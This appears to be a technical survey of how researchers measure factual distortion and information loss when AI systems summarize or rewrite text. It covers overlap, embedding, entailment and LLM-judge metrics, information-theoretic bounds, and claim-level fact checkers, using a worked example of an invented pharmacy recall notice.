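# Measuring factual distortion and information loss in AI-processed content

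## Kinds of loss and distortion, and the basic tools for measuring them

When an AI system summarizes, translates, simplifies or edits a text, the new version can give readers different facts from the original. Factual distortion is a change in the facts themselves, or in how firmly or broadly the text asserts them. Information loss is the omission of facts that the new version should have kept. Researchers measure both by comparing the source (the text that goes into the system) with the output (the text that comes out). A transformation is a step from source to output that is meant to keep some or all of the source's content. Most of these systems are now large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large collections of text and write new text on request.

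How much a distortion matters depends on the text. A missing qualifier may do little harm in a news summary, but in an insurance clause it can leave a reader without cover (Baral, 2026, *LexFlip*). In the 2024 case Moffatt v. Air Canada, which Baral also cites, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misstatement of the airline's policy. Measurement is difficult because a good output has to differ from its source. A summary is shorter and a simplification uses plainer words, so a measurement tool must distinguish the few differences that alter the facts from the many that do not.

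### A ten-fact notice

The invented notice below comes from a pharmacy. Each of its ten sentences carries one fact.

1. Elmside Pharmacy is recalling its allergy tablets.
2. The recall covers only batch 217.
3. The pharmacy sold the batch in March.
4. Some tablets in the batch contain 20 mg of the drug.
5. The label lists 10 mg.
6. The higher dose may cause dizziness.
7. The pharmacy has received no reports of injury.
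8. Patients should not take tablets from the batch.
9. The pharmacy will refund returned tablets.
10. Refunds will end on 30 June.

Suppose an AI system turns the notice into this summary:

> Elmside Pharmacy is recalling its allergy tablets. Some tablets contain 20 mg of the drug, although the label lists 10 mg. The higher dose may cause dizziness. The manufacturer has apologized.

Researchers often split such a text into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each. This summary contains five. The notice supports four of them (facts 1, 4, 5 and 6) but has nothing about the remaining one, an apology.

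Precision is the share of the output's claims that the source supports, here 4/5, or 0.8. Coverage is the share of the source's relevant facts that the output still states. If all ten facts count as relevant, coverage is 4/10, or 0.4. Either score can be high while the other is low. A summary that stated only fact 1 would have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.1. Copying all ten facts and inventing ten more would give a coverage of 1 and a precision of 0.5. When every supported claim restates a different fact, coverage equals precision multiplied by the number of claims and divided by the number of facts (0.8 × 5/10 = 0.4), so calculating coverage from precision requires knowing both of those numbers.

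Some studies combine the two numbers into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.53 here. An output with a precision of 0.4 and a coverage of 0.8 would get the same score, though its fault is very different. Precision and coverage also weight all facts equally. Losing fact 10 costs someone a refund and losing fact 8 could make someone ill, but either loss lowers coverage by 0.1.

### Types of distortion

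A contradiction conflicts with the source, as "80 mg" would conflict with fact 4. An unsupported addition, such as the manufacturer's apology, is a claim that the source neither supports nor rules out. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how test sets define AI errors, makes the same division by whether the evidence contradicts a claim, supports it or leaves it undetermined. Much of the literature calls both errors hallucinations and sorts them by where the wrong material came from. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source and an extrinsic one adds material that the source lacks. The two divisions overlap but are not the same. For example, one system in that study wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" after reading an article that mentioned Khan and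 the mayoralty but didn't say what offices he had held in the past. The error is intrinsic because it misuses material from the article, but it doesn't contradict anything the article says.

Additions (extrinsic material) seem to be far more common than misused source material (intrinsic errors). Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark one-sentence summaries that four systems wrote of 500 BBC articles, and found extrinsic material in 63–72% of the summaries and intrinsic errors in 17–20%. Those systems are old, and the journalists' own summaries contained extrinsic material just as often, because they served as introductions to the articles. LLMs show the same imbalance when they summarize book-length sources. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that 95% of the faithfulness errors in such summaries were extrinsic.

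An omission is a source fact that the output should have kept but does not state. Deciding which facts it should have kept takes judgment, since every summary leaves things out on purpose. Of the six facts missing from the pharmacy summary, most readers would call fact 8 an omission, but they might disagree about fact 3.

The remaining distortions can occur even when the output covers every topic in the source. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines certainty distortion as a meaningful change in expressed certainty during a transformation meant to preserve meaning. An example would be changing "The higher dose may cause dizziness" to "The higher dose causes dizziness." People do this too. Earlier studies the paper cites suggest that about 30% of scientific findings gain certainty or strength when the media report them.

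A change of scope widens or narrows the set of cases that a statement covers. The pharmacy summary widens the scope of the recall by omitting fact 2. Its first sentence copies fact 1 exactly, so it passes a claim-by-claim check, but a reader will conclude that the recall covers every allergy tablet the pharmacy has sold. The problem is frequent in science writing. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that the odds of containing a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for LLM summaries as for human ones.

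A change of emphasis alters the weight or tone of the content. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) checks for this in two ways. It records whether a summary's overall tone (positive, negative or neutral) differs from the source's, and whether the summary resembles the first third of the source more closely than the middle third.

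### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if the source supports what it states, and factual if what it states is true of the world. Suppose the pharmacy mistyped fact 4 and the tablets really contain 12 mg. A summary that repeats "20 mg" is faithful to the source but false. Maynez and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the journalist's summary and one model's summary of an article about the London mayoral election both added the year, "2016". The year was correct, but the article never gave it.

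Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is an error. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are correct and improve the summary. The choice affects the results, since their best system's summaries were faithful 27% of the time, but faithful or factually correct 35% of the time. Expert readers may also want more than strict faithfulness. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers thought it important that a summary not repeat wrong information from a mistaken source. Most instruments still test faithfulness, because it requires only the source and the summary. To judge factuality, Maynez and colleagues' annotators also needed Wikipedia and Google Search.

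### Tools that compare two texts

Word overlap is the oldest and simplest of the tools. *ROUGE* (2004), a software package for scoring summaries, counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a machine summary shares with summaries written by people. The same count can compare an output with its source. If a rewrite copies the 70-word pharmacy notice exactly but changes "20 mg" to "80 mg", 69 of the 70 words still match, an overlap of 98.6%. Deleting "not" from fact 8, which turns a warning into advice to take the tablets, also leaves 69 of 70. Counting two-word sequences instead helps little, because 67 of 69 still match after either edit. Harmless rewording lowers the score much more. "Do not use any pills from batch 217" keeps the warning but shares only three of the eight words of fact 8, a score of 0.38, while the dangerous version, "Patients should take tablets from the batch",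 shares seven and scores 0.88.

Embedding similarity is meant to handle synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar uses get similar lists. BERTScore, a widely used measure, computes an embedding for every token (a word or part of a word) in both texts. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, measuring similarity as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and averages the results. This lets "pills" match "tablets", but the method is weak on numbers. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a BERTScore of 0.97 for two sentences that differ only in whether revenue rose by 2% or by 20%. In another of its examples, "4%" came out closer to "40%" than to "3.56%". The method treats digits as symbols with no magnitude, so a 4 pairs easily with a 40, and the identical words around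 them keep the average high.

An entailment model takes two passages and estimates how likely it is that the first supports the second, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. With the source first, a low support score points to a contradiction or an addition in the output. With the output first, it points to an omission, because a text without fact 8 cannot support the whole notice. This reverse test suits rewrites that should keep everything, but not summaries, which omit material by design. Maynez and colleagues describe a loophole in the forward test. A source always supports its own first sentence, so a system can earn a perfect score by copying only that sentence.

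An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score one text or compare two. Belem and colleagues took the usual precautions. They labeled the source and the output only as Text A and Text B, and had the judge reason about the certainty of each before choosing a point on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They then ran every comparison again in reverse order, and counted a pair as a tie if the judge's answer changed direction. The reversal guards against position bias, a tendency to choose a text because it comes first or second. Repeating the question in the same order would not reveal this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which collected 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, found that judges with highly repeatable answers often had severe position bias.

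### Statistics for grading the tools

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates bad outputs from good ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* interprets it this way for patients with and without a disease. If a detector gives three distorted summaries scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two accurate ones 0.5 and 0.2, the distorted summary scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. *BUMP* (2022), a test set for faithfulness measures, uses AUROC because it requires no cut-off between "faithful" and "unfaithful", and *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of such measures, recommends it over correlations because it is easier to interpret. However, even a good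 AUROC does not give users a cut-off, or the number of false alarms at the one they pick.

Rank correlation is the usual statistic when people have graded the outputs on a scale. It compares two orderings and runs from 1 for identical order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for complete reversal. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs on which the orderings agree minus the share on which they disagree. If a metric ranks four summaries as people do except for one swap of neighbors, the orderings agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is 0.67. Spearman's coefficient is calculated from the differences between each item's two ranks and is 0.8 for the same swap. Maynez and colleagues found Spearman correlations with human faithfulness labels of 0.43 for an entailment model, 0.19 for BERTScore and 0.16–0.20 for the ROUGE measures.

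The human labels also need checking, which is the purpose of agreement statistics. Raw agreement overstates the annotators' reliability when one label dominates. Two people who each call 90 of 100 summaries faithful would agree on about 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieve. If they agree on 86, they achieve 4 of the remaining 18, so kappa is 0.22. In *Reliability without Validity*, raw agreement exceeded the chance-corrected figure by 33–41 percentage points for all 21 judges.

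Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups, missing labels and graded scales. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and negative values mean systematic disagreement (*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, 2025). The result depends on the type of scale the analyst assumes. When five law students rated simplified insurance clauses from 1 to 10, Baral obtained an alpha of 0.10 by treating the ratings as unordered categories and 0.33 by treating them as ordered. Conventional labels for alpha values range from "poor" to "almost perfect", but *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that researchers dispute fixed cut-offs, especially for subjective tasks.

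### What a valid instrument must do

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 LLM benchmarks and advises designers to measure the target phenomenon and nothing else. For distortion, this means that the score must change when a fact changes, but not when only the wording does. It should also agree with the judgments of careful human readers. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) adds that a measure should work across types of error and kinds of text, since one that catches only wrong names will miss a swap of "increased" and "decreased".

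Baral tested how similarity and entailment scores respond to factual changes by making 373 small edits to Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may". Each drop in score was measured as a share of the gap between the scores for an identical copy and an unrelated sentence. The embedding measures dropped by 2–4% of that gap and an entailment model by 67%. Baral did not run the same test with harmless paraphrases, so the entailment model's large drop may partly reflect sensitivity to any edit of that form. The same model gave sentences paired with themselves an average support probability of only 0.78.

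A measure still needs these tests even if it agrees with human ratings. On the insurance clauses, the difference in length between source and output had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the students' ratings, the same as one student's correlation with the average of the other four. The best embedding measure reached only 0.46. The students deducted a point for each error, and the most common error, omission, makes a text shorter. But changing "must" to "may" hardly affects the length.

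The choice of readers matters too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with three experts and at 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowd's average ratings were reliable, so carelessness does not explain the gap. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did, which suggests that the crowdworkers were consistently using different criteria.

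## What information theory says about loss in processing

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information by the uncertainty a message removes. Its theorems set limits on what any summarizer, translator or editor can preserve.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about something unknown. An outcome x with probability p(x) has a surprisal of −log₂ p(x), which is high for rare outcomes. Entropy is the average surprisal over all outcomes:

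H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Suppose the pharmacy was equally likely to have recalled any of four batches, 215 to 218. The entropy is then 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the batch. If batch 217 had a 97% chance and the others 1% each, the entropy would be only 0.24 bits, because a reader could nearly always guess the batch correctly.

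Mutual information is the amount by which reading an output Y reduces the uncertainty about a source X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains after reading Y. If four batches are equally likely, a summary that names the batch carries 2 bits about it, one that only calls it "an odd-numbered batch" carries 1 bit, and one that omits the batch carries none. These quantities are averages over the sources a system might receive, so calculating them requires the probability of each possible source, not just the text of one.

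### The data processing inequality

Suppose one system turns a source X into an output Y, and a second system turns Y into a further output Z. The data processing inequality states that Z cannot carry more information about the source than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof calculates in two ways how much information Y and Z together carry about X. The total is I(X; Y) plus whatever Z adds to Y. Z adds nothing, because the second system worked only from Y, so the total is I(X; Y). The total also equals I(X; Z) plus whatever Y adds to Z, which cannot be negative. I(X; Z) is therefore no larger than I(X; Y).

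The inequality holds only if the later step has no additional access to the text being measured, a condition that Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. If a summary of the pharmacy notice omits the batch number, a second model that sees only the summary cannot restore it, however capable the model is. The inequality no longer applies if the model can look up the notice or memorized it in training. If a model without such access reconstructs a detail too reliably for guesswork, the summary must still have contained the information.

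A model can fill a gap in a summary from general knowledge, but this doesn't recover the lost information. Suppose 90% of recall notices offer a refund, and a summary of one notice leaves out whether it does. A model that expands the summary can add "The pharmacy will refund returned tablets" and be right nine times out of ten. But it would add the same sentence if the notice offered no refund, so the sentence carries no information about what that notice says. A reader who already knows the 90% figure has 0.47 bits of uncertainty both before and after reading the sentence.

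Later steps can still be useful because the inequality limits what an ideal reader could extract, and real readers extract less. A plain-language version of a contract may leave most people better informed even though it contains less information. LLMs benefit from simpler material too. Splitting a text into separate statements can only lose information, but Xu and colleagues found that it made one LLM-based score agree better with human ratings on three of four datasets.

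### From test scores to bits

Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, turns the results of a quiz into a bound on information. For a question with m equally likely answers and a reader whose error rate is e, the remaining uncertainty is at most

H_b(e) + e log₂(m − 1)

where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the reader's answer is right.

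A question with four equally likely answers carries 2 bits. If a reader of the output answers it correctly 85% of the time, the uncertainty about whether the reader is right is 0.61 bits. When the reader is wrong, three candidates remain, which is up to 1.58 bits of uncertainty, but this happens only 15% of the time and so adds at most 0.24 bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most about 0.85 bits, so at least about 1.15 of the original 2 bits survived.

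A low score does not prove a loss, because the reader may have missed an answer that the output contains. A score of 25% gives a bound of zero even if the answer is there. The bound can also be far below the amount of information the output carries. For example, an output that rules out two of the four batches carries exactly 1 bit, but its reader will be right half the time, and for that score Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.21 bits.

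The calculation also assumes that the answers were equally likely before the reader saw the output. If people can score 85% from general knowledge, the same result is not evidence that the output conveyed any information. Testers therefore need a control group that answers the questions without seeing the output.

*COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that includes Fano's inequality as a special case. For any task that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, the result gives upper and lower bounds on the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees only the summaries. Both bounds depend on the mutual information between sources and summaries, and more mutual information never raises either bound. Mutual information is therefore a candidate for a general quality score when the summaries' eventual use is unknown. However, because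 the bounds must hold for every task, they may be loose for any particular one.

### Rate and distortion

A short summary must lose something because there are fewer short texts than long ones. Suppose notices differ in ten independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no. There are 1,024 possible notices, and each carries 10 bits. A summary that can take only 16 forms carries at most 4 bits, so it loses at least 6 bits.

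Rate-distortion theory describes the least distortion possible for a given amount of information. It needs a distortion measure, which assigns a penalty to every pairing of a source with an output. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest mutual information between source and output that any system can have while keeping the average penalty at or below D.

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (Arda and Yener, 2025) adapts the theory to summaries and derives a minimum length for each level of distortion. Its toy example has four equally likely sources, 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, whose ideal summaries are 0, 1, 00 and 111. An ideal summary has zero distortion, and any other has a distortion between 1 and 5. If summaries can have only one digit, the best policy is to write 0 for the first source and 1 for the rest. The distortions are then 0, 0, 1 and 2, an average of 0.75.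 Allowing two digits lowers the average to 0.25, and allowing three lowers it to zero.

The theory does not specify how to measure distortion; an analyst has to choose. Suppose a summary can keep only one of the ten facts in the pharmacy notice. If distortion is the share of facts lost, all ten possible summaries have a distortion of 0.9. If the analyst gives the warning not to take the tablets ten times the weight of any other fact, keeping only the warning gives a distortion of 9/19, or 0.47, and keeping only some other fact gives 18/19, or 0.95. The length limit is the same in both cases, but only under the second measure does keeping the warning result in less distortion than keeping another fact.

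Researchers have measured information loss in different ways. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) uses the percentage of questions that a summary leaves unanswered. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025), He, Narayan and colleagues have a second model answer questions from the summary, and they measure loss as one minus that model's accuracy.

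For real news articles, Arda and Yener measured distortion as the squared distance between the embeddings of article and summary. They could not estimate the probabilities of the articles, because their dataset had about 300,000 articles and there are about 10⁵⁰ possible strings of ten words. They therefore assumed that the embeddings followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, for which a formula gives the minimum length at each level of distortion. The resulting curve was a plausible lower bound for three existing summarizers, but it fails at low distortion because it requires infinite length for zero distortion, which a system can achieve by copying the article. The distance between embeddings would probably also be close to zero for some serious errors, such as Baral's changes of "must" to "may".

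### Estimates for real summaries

Researchers estimate the mutual information between real sources and summaries because calculating it would require the probability of every possible text. Darrin and colleagues propose a measure called COSMIC, which computes embeddings of the sources and summaries, fits a mixture of four Gaussian distributions, and estimates how much the summary embeddings reduce the uncertainty about the source embeddings.

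COSMIC was competitive with older measures but not clearly better. One test used four classifiers, including one for sentiment and one for emotion, to check how often a summary received the same label as its source. COSMIC's correlations with this outcome were 0.56–0.63, and BERTScore's were higher on all four tasks, sometimes only slightly. COSMIC was better at predicting whether summaries had embeddings similar to those of their sources (0.81 against 0.61). On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, its Kendall's tau was 0.54 for relevance and 0.53 for consistency with the source. The single-word version of ROUGE scored 0.58 and 0.55 but, unlike COSMIC, needs human-written summaries.

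COSMIC also grades a summarizer over a whole collection of texts. Scoring individual summaries the same way produced no useful correlations. Even SummEval's 1,700 samples were too few for a reliable estimate. Scores from different collections are not comparable because they depend on the entropy of the sources. For example, one version of the summarization model BART scored 55.5 on one news collection and 48.7 on another.

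He et al. use a language model's probabilities instead of embeddings. For each summary, they compare the probability of writing it from its own source with the average probability of writing it across all N sources in the test. The estimate is the average logarithm of this ratio. On a set of web pages, the estimate had a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

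This estimate cannot exceed log N. The question-answering tests used 20 documents, so the maximum was 4.3 bits, which a summary reaches once the model can identify which document it came from. Among 20 notices on different subjects, "A pharmacy is recalling allergy tablets" would be enough. Some of the larger models reached the maximum on patient records, where the measure could no longer distinguish a good summary from a better one. Small models gave high probabilities to nonsense, so the researchers mostly calculated the probabilities with a larger model from a different family.

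Other estimators score individual pairs of texts. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) introduced GEM, which measures how much reading one text raises a model's probability of writing another text on the same subject. In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) ask an LLM for the probabilities. One of their test sets records the first word that people think of after seeing another word. After "shove", 94% of people answer "push", which makes up 0.05% of answers overall. The ratio is 1,880, so this pair shares 10.9 bits. The highest rank correlation between the LLM's estimates and the true values was 0.78. On two of the three test sets, the main difficulty was the base rate, such as the 0.05% for "push", which a model cannot know from the pair alone.

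Large amounts of mutual information are hard to prove from samples. Robertson and Koyejo (2025) show in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* that, without assumptions about the distribution of texts, the amount anyone can guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. By their formula, guaranteeing 100 bits would take on the order of 100 trillion pairs of texts.

They therefore use a different measure of shared information, one with a fixed maximum. An LLM reads two outputs and decides whether they have the same source. The score is the share of matching pairs it accepts plus the share of non-matching pairs it rejects, minus one. On seven summarization datasets, this method achieved an AUROC of 0.73–0.77 in distinguishing pairs of faithful outputs from pairs in which one output was manipulated or careless. However, a system could raise its score by adding details from the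 source, useful or not. The method is also likely to miss small errors, since a summary with "80 mg" instead of "20 mg" still clearly comes from the pharmacy notice.

Xu and colleagues compared several of these measures on 800 SummEval summaries, using human-written summaries as references. The best information measure had a rank correlation of 0.21 with human ratings, against 0.25 for BERTScore and 0.40–0.48 for four LLM judges. But the information measures were much harder to manipulate. When the researchers altered texts without adding facts, for instance by inserting filler or exaggerating opinions, the LLM judges' scores rose significantly in 18–26 of 30 tests. The best information measure's scores never rose significantly.

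The data processing inequality predicts this resistance, but it applies to true mutual information and may not hold for an estimate. GEM's scores rose slightly when an LLM reworded and reorganized peer reviews without adding facts.

### Information and importance

Mutual information does not depend on whether the output is true. Suppose a system swaps "should" and "should not" in every notice it processes. Anyone who knows about the swap can recover the originals, so no information is lost, but each output gives dangerous advice. Detecting this error requires comparing the meaning of each output with that of its original.

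Measuring information in bits also doesn't reflect how much each fact matters to readers. If the pharmacy notice included a random eight-digit reference number, that number would carry 26.6 bits. The warning not to take the tablets carries at most 1 bit, and almost none if nearly every recall notice includes such a warning. Measured in bits, a summary that kept the number and dropped the warning would be far better than one that did the reverse.

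A distortion measure can give the warning more weight, but someone has to set the weights or train a model to predict which facts readers need. The weighting matters even when the summary's length is fixed. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) compares two instructions for summarizing financial documents in the same number of bullet points. One asks for the facts that seem most material, and the other asks for the comparisons, caveats and qualifiers that readers need to interpret each point. The two summaries could contain the same number of bits and still lead an investor to different decisions.

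## Checking each claim in the output against the source

Researchers locate false statements in an output by checking its statements against the source one by one. Information measures, which describe how much an output shares with its source, rarely locate them. The main checking methods date from 2020 to 2024, and detectors still build on them.

One error can show how the methods differ. Suppose a summary of the pharmacy notice copies facts 1, 6 and 8 and adds a fourth sentence:

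> The pharmacy sold the batch in March and will refund returned tablets until 30 July.

The sentence combines facts 3, 9 and 10, but refunds end on 30 June. A customer who relied on the summary could return the tablets a month late and get no refund.

### Question-answering checks

A question about a faithful summary should have the same answer in the source. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduces QAGS, a measure based on this idea. QAGS picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary. For each phrase, a language model writes ten questions that the phrase could answer. QAGS discards duplicates and questions that look unanswerable, then keeps the 20 most probable ones. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, by copying a few words of the text. The score is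 the average word overlap (F1) between the paired answers.

For the faulty sentence, a likely question is "When will refunds end?" The answers are "30 July" and "30 June", which share one word out of two, so the wrong date still scores 0.5. Requiring an exact match would lower the score to zero, but it would also penalize correct answers that use different words. When Wang and colleagues tried exact matching on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.55 to 0.46. QAGS misses the error altogether if none of its 20 questions is about the deadline.

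The correlation of 0.55 was nearly twice the best word-overlap measure's 0.30. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries that reuse less of the articles' wording, QAGS reached only 0.17, against 0.13 for word overlap. Increasing the number of questions from five to 50 raised the correlation on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries from 0.42 to 0.58.

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions about the source. The precision half of their measure works much like QAGS. The recall half estimates how many of the source's questions the summary can answer:

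recall = Σ W(q) A(q) / Σ W(q)

A(q) is the probability that the summary contains an answer to question q, and W(q) is the estimated probability that the question is important. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It gives an overall grade but is less sensitive to false statements than precision alone. On SummEval, the full score correlated at 0.42 with human ratings of consistency with the source, compared with 0.47 for precision alone. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarization system for languages with few training resources, still uses both QAGS and QuestEval.

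### Entailment between pairs of sentences

Entailment models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences and often fail on long texts. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the article. An entailment model given the full article and summary still assigned a 0.91 probability that the article supported the summary.

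SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the model on every pair. For the same example, this produces a matrix of support probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
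| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The basic version keeps the highest score in each column, which comes from the source sentence that best supports that part of the summary. It then averages these scores to get 0.67. The user can also tell from the 0.04 which sentence to look at.

The basic version uses only one extreme value per column, so a single outlier can distort its result. A trained version counts how many scores in the column fall into each of 50 ranges and learns a weight for each range. Laban and colleagues compared the methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful outputs that a detector accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Random guessing scores 50%. On six sets of news summaries, the trained version scored 74.4%, the basic version 72.1% and QuestEval 69.4%. SummaC processed about 430 articles a minute on one graphics processor, compared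 with 23 for QuestEval.

No single sentence in the notice mentions the sale, the refund and the deadline, so every score in the refund sentence's column will probably be low. SummaC would therefore catch the error, but it would probably also flag the correct sentence ending in "30 June". Laban and colleagues recognize this weakness with summary sentences that merge several source sentences. Using pairs of neighboring source sentences raised the trained version's accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7%, and it would not help here because fact 3 is several sentences away from facts 9 and 10.

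### Splitting the output into atomic claims

A long sentence is often partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in short biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The paper therefore splits each text into atomic claims and calculates its precision, the share of claims that are supported, which it calls the FActScore.

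A system's score is the average over all its texts, excluding requests it declined. Min and colleagues designed the measure to test factuality, with Wikipedia as the reference. Replacing Wikipedia with the source text turns the measure into a test of faithfulness.

People first checked the biographies by hand, which cost about $4 per biography because each contained 26–41 claims. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3%, and those of PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

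In the automatic version, an LLM splits the text into claims, a search program finds related passages in Wikipedia, and an LLM uses the passages to answer "True or False?" for one claim at a time. One such estimator put ChatGPT's score at 58.7%, very close to the human result, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections had largely cancelled out. With ChatGPT as the checker, the verdicts on individual claims were more accurate, but the estimate was worse, at 65.1%, because most of the mistakes were in accepting unsupported claims. A checker that ranks systems well may therefore be poor at identifying which claims in a text are wrong.

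FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the reference doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions.

The faulty sentence contains three claims, one each about the sale, the refund and the deadline. A checker that reads fact 10 should reject the claim about the deadline. The three copied sentences add three more claims, so five of the summary's six claims are correct and its score is 0.83. The splitter can also make mistakes. If it drops the date and writes only "The pharmacy will refund returned tablets", the checker can't catch the error.

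### Trained checkers

AlignScore and MiniCheck are language models trained specifically for this task. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore was trained on datasets for seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences, finds the highest-scoring chunk for each sentence, and averages those scores. This is the SummaC procedure with larger pieces of source text. The whole pharmacy notice fits into one chunk, so AlignScore can combine facts 3, 9 and 10, and has a better chance of accepting "30 June" while rejecting "30 July".

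*MiniCheck* (2024) used 35,000 training examples, compared with AlignScore's 4.7 million, but made many of them deliberately difficult. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined. "Refunds will end on 30 June" could become "Refunds will end on the day of the summer fair" and "The summer fair is on 30 June." GPT-4 then wrote one document that included all these sentences and another that left one out. The complete document supports the claim but the other usually doesn't, so a model must check every fact to learn to tell them apart. A second set of examples came from real documents, from which the researchers deleted one sentence at a time.

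The paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets of claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported. On its 13,000 test claims, average balanced accuracy was 74.7% for MiniCheck, 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the whole test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. MiniCheck has no separate label for contradictions, so it would give "30 July" and an invented apology from the manufacturer the same label.

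### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no extra training, only a prompt with the source, the output and instructions. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash a typical prompt, which defined a hallucination as information that the article does not support. Each judge had to explain its decision and quote the first unsupported words it found, or answer "none". For the pharmacy summary, a good reply would quote "30 July" and explain that the notice gives 30 June. Because each judge gives only one quotation, its replies can be used to sort summaries into good and bad but not to count the errors in them.

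A judge reads the whole notice and can combine facts from different parts of it, so it avoids SummaC's difficulty with the merged sentence. It could still miss the error if it confirmed that the pharmacy offers refunds without comparing the dates. This is more likely when it has to give one verdict on a long summary. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) found that judges can also favor their own knowledge over the source, though no model would have prior knowledge of an invented pharmacy's refund deadline.

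The methods can be combined. For example, a judge can check atomic claims one at a time, which makes the deadline harder to overlook but requires six verdicts instead of one.

### Choices that change the score

The size of the unit affects the score even if the checker makes no mistakes. The pharmacy summary scores 5/6 if the unit is a claim, 3/4 if it is a sentence, and zero if it is the whole summary. A figure such as "83% faithful" therefore means little without the unit.

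Checking smaller units locates errors more precisely but does not reliably improve the verdicts. *MiniCheck* split the claims in LLM-AggreFact into atomic facts and accepted a claim only if all its facts passed. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, and the MiniCheck model's fell by 1.4. Most claims contained two to four facts, so the number of checks rose by about the same factor. *MiniCheck* also used GPT-4 to rewrite claims so that each made sense on its own, for instance by replacing pronouns with names. This changed 11–57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but did not improve accuracy either.

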